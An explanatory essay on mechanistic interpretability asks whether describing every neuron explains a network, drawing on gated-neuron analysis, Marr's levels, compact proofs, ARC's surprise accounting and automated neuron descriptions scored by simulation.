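# Can neural networks be explained by describing each neuron?

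## What a neuron computes and what describing it can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, with adjustable numbers, called weights, on the connections between them. Training gradually changes the weights, over a very large number of examples, until the network does its task well, such as recognising what is in a photograph or, for a large language model, predicting the next piece of a text. Engineers do not decide what each neuron will do, so researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards.

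Anyone who has a copy of a network can read every number in it. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares this to having a compiled computer program without its source code. Such a program is complete and exact, and a machine can run it, but it lacks the variable names that would tell a programmer what it is for. Olah writes that a reverse engineer must first work out how to divide the memory into variables, and then what each variable means. Neurons are the obvious candidates for the variables of a neural network, and much of the disagreement about explaining networks is over whether they are the right ones.

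### The arithmetic of one neuron

In its older form, a neuron multiplies each number in its input x by a weight and adds up the results, giving a sum written w·x. It then passes the sum through a fixed curve called the nonlinearity. One common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Since w·x is large when the input resembles the pattern of the weights, such a neuron measures how much of that pattern is present. Neurons have a special standing in the network because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. Without nonlinearities, one could replace a layer's neurons with mixtures of them and adjust the next layer's weights to keep the same function, but this is generally impossible when nonlinearities are present.

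A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer adds to this vector the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP layer, which works on each position separately (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token that might come next. The neurons are the hidden units inside the MLP layers, and a neuron's activation is the single number it outputs at one position.

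Many current language models use a gated kind of neuron, SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer introduced in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). A SwiGLU neuron has two lists of input weights, a gate vector g and an "up" vector u:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The neuron's third list of weights is its output vector, which the model multiplies by the activation and adds to the residual stream.

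Take a case in which g·x = 2 and u·x = −3. SiLU(2) is 2 divided by 1.135, or about 1.76, and 1.76 times −3 is about −5.3. The neuron therefore subtracts 5.3 times its output vector from the residual stream. If u·x were 3, it would add the same amount. With the other combinations of signs the results are as follows:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.3 |
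| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.7 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.7 |

A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be negative. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles and often describe them separately, because they can have different functions. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows a neuron in Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose most negative activations occur on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and whose most positive ones occur on phrases like "east coast". Which pole counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both u and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

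The two lower rows of the table, where the gate is negative, are easy to overlook. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so the neuron's activation is usually small in these cases, and earlier researchers often treated it as zero. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron for which these small values matter, and which also shows how two descriptions of one neuron can disagree.

### Four things called "describing a neuron"

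Suppose a neuron in a language model has a gate vector that responds when the current token is "bank". Its up vector gives a positive number if the earlier text was about rivers and a negative one if it was about money. Its output vector makes later words like "erosion" and "fishing" more likely and words like "loan" and "deposit" less likely. In a sentence about a firm that owes money to the bank, g·x might be 2 and u·x might be −3. The neuron then subtracts 5.3 times its output vector, which makes "loan" more likely.

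A description of this neuron could list its three vectors. This would be exact, and anyone who also had x could use it to compute the activation, but it would not mention the word "bank". A description could instead say what makes the neuron fire, which is the word "bank", positively near rivers and negatively near money. It could also say what the neuron adds to the output, which is a push towards words about water at one pole and words about lending at the other. Or it could explain the neuron's role among the other neurons. Attention and earlier neurons supply information about the topic, this neuron uses it to determine which sense of "bank" the writer meant, and later neurons use the result to help choose a verb.

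None of the last three descriptions can replace another. A second neuron could have the same gate and up vectors but an output vector that promotes the French word "rive" over "banque". It would fire on exactly the same texts, so the same description of firing would apply, but it would help with translation. A neuron's role also depends on the network around it. If a later neuron always canceled what the first neuron adds, the first neuron's weights, firing and immediate effect would be unchanged, but it would no longer affect what the model writes.

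Even predicting when a neuron fires from its weights requires outside information, because the weights do not show which inputs it will receive. One example is neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines this neuron with a tool that sorts activations by the four sign combinations of g·x and u·x. The neuron's output vector corresponds closely to the token "again", and both input vectors correspond to the opposite of "again". Since the two input vectors are similar, g·x and u·x should usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. But on a sample of about 20 million tokens, the activation was mostly negative, with a positive gate and a negative u·x in 67.7% of cases. The strongest of those activations tended to come before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead", with no obvious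 connection to "again".

The connection appeared only where both numbers were negative, which happened 17.34% of the time. In those cases, the largest activations often fell on words like "once", where "again" was a plausible next word, and the neuron made "again" slightly more likely. Someone with only the weights would have guessed wrongly about the neuron's firing, while someone with only a list of its strongest activations overall would have missed its effect on "again". This is just one of several neurons that Gerstner and Schütze picked because they expected to be able to interpret them, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise.

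Most research describes only part of a neuron's role. Gerstner and Schütze divide the research into studies of what causes a neuron to activate, which are probably the most common, studies of what effect it has, and a rarer group that relates the two. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies the role itself by tracing how upstream neurons drive a neuron's activation and how downstream neurons use its output. It treats the similarity of the texts that activate the neuron as secondary.

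### Features, circuits and ablation

How simple a neuron looks can depend on how it is described. A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several things that seem unrelated. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Someone who looked only at the topics of the texts that activate the invented neuron would find riverside walks and mortgages and might call it polysemantic, while someone who knew its role would say it does one job. Tigges and colleagues make the general point that whether a neuron is called polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

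A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a car here". Researchers often take it to be a direction in the network's activations, which may line up with one neuron or run across many. Olah admits that a satisfying definition is surprisingly hard to find. Defining features as meaningful properties that people can put into words excludes any that people do not understand. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". He also suggests that features are the properties that would ideally each have their own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks have too few neurons for this, and that they represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. If that is right, we should expect polysemantic neurons.

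A circuit is a set of parts, together with the connections between them, that produces one behaviour. To check whether a proposed circuit is the right one, researchers use ablation: they switch a part off, or hold its activation at a fixed value such as its average over many texts, and see what changes. Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Arora and colleagues measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit:

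faithfulness = (score of the circuit alone − score with everything ablated) / (score of the whole model − score with everything ablated)

In one of their tests, the model is given "The parents" and the score is how strongly it favours "are" over "is". If the whole model scored 4, the circuit alone 3 and the fully ablated model 0, the faithfulness would be 0.75. A second measure, completeness, uses the same calculation but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, since nothing outside it should be able to produce the behaviour. Both scores depend on the behaviour and texts the researcher picks, so a faithful circuit for verb agreement is not evidence about anything else the model can do.

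### Levels of explanation

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed that an account of what each nerve cell responds to and passes on is a "complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". The vision scientist David Marr shared the excitement behind this idea but later rejected it. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book on vision, Marr argues that someone who found the apocryphal "grandmother cell", which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, would learn that it exists, but not why it is there or how the brain builds it out of simpler cells. His evidence was that people who really knew the answers could program them on a computer, but the discovery of cells that respond to hands had not enabled anybody to program a hand detector. This test works less well for artificial networks, because anyone can copy the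 weights of one that recognises hands and have a working hand detector without understanding it.

Marr instead separated three levels for explaining a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to current AI. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. Marr's example was a cash register, which does arithmetic and must give the same total regardless of the order in which the goods go through. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that lead to the answer, such as adding column by column and carrying. The implementation level concerns what carries out those steps, such as gears or a chip. For a language model, Ku and colleagues put the training objective of predicting the next token at the computational level, and neurons and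 circuits at the implementation level.

The middle level is the difficult one. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that Marr's scheme applies only trivially to a trained network until somebody has interpreted it. Before that, one can call the network's vectors its representations and the whole calculation its algorithm, which is true but uninformative. A list of weights therefore belongs at the bottom level. A description of a neuron's role is a step towards the middle level, though how large a step is debatable.

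### The question at full scale

An account of every neuron would be long, but it is now feasible. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* released GPT-4's explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), and Choi and colleagues have published a description of each pole of every neuron, 917,504 in total. Both models are small by present standards.

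Researchers disagree about whether correct descriptions of every neuron would explain the network, even if they covered what each neuron adds and its role as well as what makes it fire. One view is that they would only restate the network in another notation, because a reader would still have to work out what hundreds of thousands of true sentences mean together. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is far more hopeful about neurons, and holds that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks, which people can study directly. Anthropic's position in 2023 was that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, so researchers must first extract better units, usually by training a second network to find features. Other researchers care less about the choice of unit and look for the explanation in the connections. Some, following Marr, expect to find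 it at a level above the parts.

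## The view that a complete account of every neuron only restates the network

Anyone who downloads a network has a complete account of it, but nobody understands the network as a result. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) base their argument on this fact. Defining a network that learns to recognise objects takes less than 100 lines of code, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. Training then sets millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels they understand how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

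They think researchers lack an intermediate language, somewhere between the training code and the weights, in which people could describe compactly how the trained network works. They suggest that with such a language, a programmer could write a strong image recogniser or Go player directly, without training anything. Writing such a program is a stricter test than Marr's, since nobody could pass it by copying a trained network's weights.

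Lillicrap and Kording illustrate compactness with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules in order of priority is unbeatable. Nobody knows a similarly short list for Go. Any small set of rules leaves out many others that would improve a player's results, and attempts to distil the game into instructional books have largely failed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make this point more formally in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. When a network f turns an input x into an output y, the trace of the computation is the record of every step between x and y, including each neuron's activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Such a proof exists for every network and every input, and it is accurate and complete. They still consider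 it a poor explanation in most cases, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "re-description fallacy" for mistaking a restatement of a network for an explanation of it. They criticize attempts to settle arguments about what language models can do by saying that the models only predict the next token, or only multiply matrices. Both statements are true, but they don't identify which causes inside the model lead from a particular input to a particular output. They add that somebody could in principle write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but that this description on its own would be useless for explaining what the model does in a given context.

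### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows what such a record leaves out. It takes two numbers, x and y, and has two ReLU neurons, whose activations it adds together:

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

One neuron outputs the amount by which x exceeds y, or zero if it doesn't. The other outputs the amount by which y exceeds x, or zero. The network adds the two activations. If x is 7 and y is 3, the activations are 4 and 0, and the network outputs 4. If x is 3 and y is 7, they are 0 and 4, and the network again outputs 4. The network therefore computes the distance between the two numbers by adding the activations, although neither neuron computes it alone. If the network subtracted the second activation instead, both neurons would have the same activations as before, but the output would be x − y, which can be negative.

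Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 99, and someone wants to verify that the network always outputs the distance between them. They could write out the trace for all 10,000 pairs. Each trace has two subtractions, two ReLUs and an addition, so the full record has 50,000 steps. They could also consider just two cases. If x is at least as large as y, the activations are x − y and 0, which add up to the distance. If y is larger, they are 0 and y − x, which also add up to the distance. This argument takes a few lines and holds for all numbers, while the 10,000 traces don't cover inputs such as x = 100.

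The two-case argument uses only what the two neurons compute and how the network combines them. So a complete account of the neurons, with their output weights, implies that the network computes distance, but the reader has to work this out. That is easy with two neurons. However, each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so a network with 20 of them could have up to 1,048,576 combinations to consider. Someone who had a correct list of a large network's neurons would still have to do most of the work of explaining it.

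### Measuring compactness with proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give the vague word "compact" a measurable meaning. They try to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number b. Each proof consists of a computation that produces b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this computation never produces a number above the true accuracy. Since the argument is short compared with the weights, they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. They measure the proof's tightness by how close b is to the true accuracy.

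At one extreme, a brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy but takes the most operations and, like the 10,000 traces, requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes almost no work. A proof that is both short and tight has to use something about how the network works, so it can be evidence that somebody has understood the network.

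Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each has a single attention head and no MLP layer, so it contains no neurons in the sense used here. The measure still applies, because it can be used on any part of a network. The head gives each of the four numbers a weight and copies those with the most weight to the output. A number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, so 50 gets roughly 40 times as much as 47, and the largest number usually gets most of the weight.

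They then devised 102 ways of turning this account into a proof. The results for three of them, averaged over the 151 transformers, show the trade-off:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that the output is a weighted mixture of what the head copies from each position. If the transformer is right on simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof uses the whole account of the head, including the claim that its attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.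 It replaces parts of the transformer with simpler approximations and assumes the worst about whatever they leave out. Gross and colleagues compare this to a pessimistic ablation, which sets every unexplained part to the value that would do the most damage.

Two of their findings support the idea that proof length tracks understanding. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of the transformer's numbers unexplained. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be better when the approximation fitted the transformer more closely, so a more faithful account improved the bound without lengthening the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, accordingly treats compact proofs as a general way to grade mechanistic explanations, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

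The method also ran into a problem that Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The head's attention depends on a product of four matrices, and that product is very close to a simple pattern. To shorten the proof further, they tried to simplify each matrix before multiplying. This introduces small errors that mostly don't accumulate in practice. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of errors, which is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was too weak to be useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, every compact account of the network will leave out some behaviour that the full computation captures.

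### When every neuron is easy to describe

The case that bears most directly on neurons is modular addition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that receive two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 58 and output the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. These transformers have one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had found that such networks turn each number into waves, such as cos(ka) and sin(ka), at a handful of frequencies k, and that the MLP layer turns waves in half of a + b into waves in a + b, which the network can compare with each possible answer c. But they had confirmed what the layer does only by running it on all the inputs. Yip and colleagues object that this restates the layer's function without compressing it.

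They looked at the neurons individually and found them unusually tidy. Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency, which accounts for over 96% of the variation in its input and over 98% of the variation in its output weights for most neurons. Each neuron also has a phase φ, which says how far its wave is shifted. The shift in its output weights is almost exactly twice the shift in its input. Apart from scaling factors, a neuron's contribution to the score of answer c is therefore:

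ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

A frequency and a phase for each of the 512 neurons would describe the layer almost completely, but we still wouldn't know why the layer gives the right answer, since no neuron does so alone. Because of the second factor in the formula, each neuron always favours the same answers. It fires most strongly when one of those answers is correct, but it also fires for many other sums, and then it supports wrong answers.

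The explanation is in the way the contributions add up. Within each frequency, the phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is close to adding up the formula over every possible phase, which is an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b on the 59-hour clock, which is the correct answer. Individual neurons' support for wrong answers cancels out. The layer estimates the area under a curve by filling it with narrow rectangles, one per neuron. Each neuron's phase gives its rectangle's position, and the neuron's weights give the width.

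In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differs from the true integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Without running the network on all pairs of inputs, they could guarantee only that the error is at most 48% to 70%. Computing this bound takes a number of steps that grows in proportion to the number of neurons and possible answers. Any bound under 100% shows that the account has some content, but this one is far above the actual error. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave holes in others, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues do not know how to account for the cancellation efficiently. Gross and colleagues had much the same difficulty with noise.

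The account also holds for most of the networks that Yip and colleagues trained. Of 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten neurons where the frequencies differed. The phases were close to evenly spread in 54 of the 100. The researchers also calculated the errors separately for each frequency in all 100 networks, and in 82% of cases every error was below 0.1.

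The formula above leaves out a factor, |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for all neurons of one frequency. The network's scores fit the formula better without this factor (R² of 0.98, against 0.86 with it), even though the network should have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones when the factor is near zero. This is because most neurons also contain a weak second wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the correct answer just where the main wave fails. A description of each neuron by its main frequency alone would be more than nine tenths correct but would miss this mechanism, which makes the network more reliable.

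### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that helped to fund the work on compact proofs, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between parts, including ones that nobody has any reason to expect. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton proposes to assume by default that parts have no special relationship and to revise the estimate whenever somebody points one out. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, without first proving that the digits behave like random ones. ARC calls the result a heuristic explanation and grades it in bits:

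total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, which is 1 bit, so the total is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND, and reduces the total, including the explanation, to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this gate by gate lengthens the explanation to 23 bits but leaves no surprise, because "something or its opposite" is always true.

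A list of all the gates would be as complete as a list of all the neurons in a network, and it would contain the reason for the constant output without making it visible. The 23-bit explanation also mentions every gate, but unlike the list, it describes how the gates in one half correspond to those in the other. The exact bit counts depend on assumptions, such as that AND and OR were the only possible gates, so they are better for comparing explanations of the same circuit than as absolute measures.

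Under ARC's surprise accounting, a long list is also acceptable if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. For example, if a network has simply memorised a set of unrelated facts, a table of those facts could meet this standard, even though it looks like the kind of restatement that critics complain about.

### Very small networks that nobody has fully explained

In January 2026 ARC released a collection of tiny networks as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand whole models. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a sequence of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. It describes three of these in detail:

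| Parameters | Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | not fully understood |

ARC sets a demanding standard for understanding a network. An explanation must let us estimate the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. The understanding is full if the total surprise, measured in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to find the network.

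The 10-parameter network meets this standard. Its output is made of a few flat pieces, like a folded sheet of paper, and ARC worked out the slope of each one. On two of the pieces, the network weights its two inputs equally to within about one part in 2,000. This predicts an error rate of around 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The total surprise is about 40 bits. But this method requires checking every piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the input sequence. For the 32-parameter network, ARC already had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

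ARC studied the 432-parameter network neuron by neuron and found approximate formulas for five of its 16 neurons. One neuron holds the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none is positive. Another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. The other three hold the maximum so far minus the latest number, though two of them leave one particular earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving numbers out would help with the task because if removing a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. These descriptions are much better than any that exist for a typical neuron in a language model, but ARC considers its explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, the small errors in the formulas add up, and the formulas do not yet yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

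ARC also used the idea of leaving numbers out to build a 22-neuron network by hand. It is 99% accurate, better than the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording said a good intermediate language would let people design a working network without training it, as ARC did here. Yet ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those of the handmade one. So someone can know a good way to do a task and still not know much about how a particular network does it.

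ARC does not claim to have explained the 432-parameter network with other units either, so the failure there does not count against neuron descriptions alone. Many researchers would also accept an explanation that falls short of estimating the network's accuracy. ARC says that even matching the precision of random sampling with the same amount of computing would be a major breakthrough. Later in 2026, ARC announced a contest to improve such estimates for MLPs with random weights, which are simpler to analyse because they have no structure from training.

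### Do these arguments rule out neurons?

The arguments are most convincing against accounts made up of weights or traces. They are weaker against descriptions in words, which are far shorter than what they describe. Llama-3.1-8B has about 17,500 parameters for every neuron in its MLP layers, so one sentence per neuron would be much shorter than a list of the parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest, as a rough standard, that the length of a good explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. One sentence per neuron could meet that standard in networks that grow by becoming wider, since each neuron then has more weights, but the sentences could still be inaccurate.

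The more serious problem is that such sentences compress each neuron separately. In the addition network, the explanation came from two regularities across neurons. The output phase is always double the input phase, and the phases are spread around the circle. Yip and colleagues found these regularities by measuring each neuron's phases and plotting them against each other. Nobody would find them by reading 512 descriptions without comparing them. The short explanation is still a statement about neurons, and they reached it by describing the neurons. The same is true of the two-case argument about distance. These examples show that an account of every neuron is unfinished until somebody supplies a shorter argument from the neurons to the behaviour, but not that neurons are the wrong place to start.

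A defender of neuron accounts can also argue that any explanation of a mechanism must eventually describe its parts. Millière and Buckner themselves say that a mechanistic explanation identifies the components of a system, how they affect each other, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. The statement "It computes the distance between x and y" would be equally true of a network that had memorised all 10,000 answers, and one cannot use it to predict the effect of removing a neuron. With an account of the parts, one can predict that without the neuron for y − x, the network would output zero whenever y was larger than x and would otherwise work normally. On this view, the critics can reasonably ask for an account of how the parts are organised, but that account would still need the list of parts.

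I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it does not establish that the parts must be neurons.

The transformers that pick the largest of four numbers have no MLP neurons, and Gross and colleagues explained them through the pattern in a product of matrices. The reply also doesn't show that every part needs its own description, because in the addition network one formula, with a different phase for each neuron, covers almost all the neurons.

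Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the compact accounts the critics want often don't exist for large networks. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions. They attribute this to the world the networks learn from, which contains facts that no general principle would let anyone derive, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable, but the cells of a brain may each be different, and Lillicrap and Kording expect a similar problem with trained networks.

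ARC is working on the opposite assumption. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" but considers it very likely that a good explanation of such a model exists in principle. The director puts the chance that anyone can find it with a reasonable amount of effort at less than even.

If Lillicrap and Kording are right, the demand for compactness counts against every detailed account of a large network, whether its units are neurons or something else. They advise studying the architecture, the training objective and the learning rule, which are simple enough to write down. That knowledge is very useful for building networks, but it does not explain how any particular network works. Yip and colleagues trained all 151 of their addition networks with the same code, but in about a third of them at least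 some neurons did not fit the pattern.

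## Describing neurons in words, and testing the descriptions

People used to write descriptions of neurons by hand, after looking through the texts or images that activated each neuron most strongly. That is too slow for a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so in 2023 OpenAI had its model GPT-4 write the descriptions and grade their accuracy. OpenAI credits the initial idea to Nick Cammarata and the grading method to William Saunders.

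*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the four steps of OpenAI's method. First, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, marked with the activation on each token, and asked for a short description. Next came simulation, in which GPT-4 received only the description and some new excerpts and predicted the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. Finally, the researchers calculated the description's simulation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if the description is no help.

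Suppose the description is "cities in France" and a new excerpt contains the words "the French city Lyon". The neuron's real activations on these words are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The simulating model predicts 0, 5, 0 and 10, with some activation on "French" as well as "Lyon". The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations, which is 0.87. Its square, 0.76, is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for. If the real activations were all twice as large, the score would still be 0.87, because correlation ignores scale.

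By this measure, most of OpenAI's descriptions were poor. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Only about 1,000 to 2,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which accounts for 64% or more. OpenAI found that most of these neurons were not very interesting, that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and that the method worked less well on larger models. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to a description and then revised it based on the neuron's activations on them.

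### A description for every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, made the method cheaper and raised the scores. They searched a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and separated positive activations from negative ones. The biggest improvement came from generating many descriptions of each neuron and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

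One of their examples shows why this helps. A neuron's strongest activations came from a notice to shareholders, a Russian text about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The explaining model proposed five descriptions, including these four:

| Proposed description | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
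| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |

The passages share no topic, but they contain words such as "ABLE", "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito". A reader looking for a theme could easily miss this, while the scores make the right answer obvious.

Choi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do the simulating, because scoring dozens of candidates for every neuron with a model as large as GPT-4 would have been too expensive. They also trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the highest-scoring descriptions of 2,000 neurons, then used it to write the descriptions in their public database, making 25 attempts for each pole. The whole job cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. They later trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write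 descriptions too, and its descriptions scored slightly higher.

Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with ones that a human expert, one of the authors, wrote for 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could check drafts against the simulator. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. But the simulator had been trained on automated descriptions, which might have given them an advantage, so they repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model without that training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's.

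The automated descriptions stayed ahead, but the same descriptions accounted for only about 14% of the variation, down from about 37%, because a different model was reading them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, consider this a key limitation of simulation. A high score can mean the description is good or the simulating model is good at finding patterns. The scores are also hard to compare with OpenAI's average of 0.15, which comes from a different network and different texts.

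### What the strongest activations leave out

OpenAI and Transluce both wrote their descriptions from the few passages that activate a neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown that such passages can be misleading in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied a language model from 2018. They looked at neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among 164,246 sentences from the question site Quora, those that activated the neuron most included questions about what a song means, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences were unrelated to songs and suggested a different meaning for the neuron, and those from a collection of books suggested yet another.

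Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a consistent pattern and had no reason to doubt it. Other neurons had the same problem. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. One reason seems to be that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly in one dataset need not resemble those in another. Choi and colleagues mixed chats with web pages to bring out more of what a neuron responds to, but even in a mixed collection, only a few passages rank at the very top for activation.

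Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's work happens at the top. They used ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activate the neuron most:

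| Photographs included | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% matters seven or eight times as much as an average one, but these photographs are so few that they contribute very little in total. Some popular methods describe a neuron from even fewer photographs. One uses the top 15, which account for about 0.3% of the effect. The measure may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, since it counts helpful and harmful changes alike, and many tiny changes can add up to a large total. The proportions could also differ in language models.

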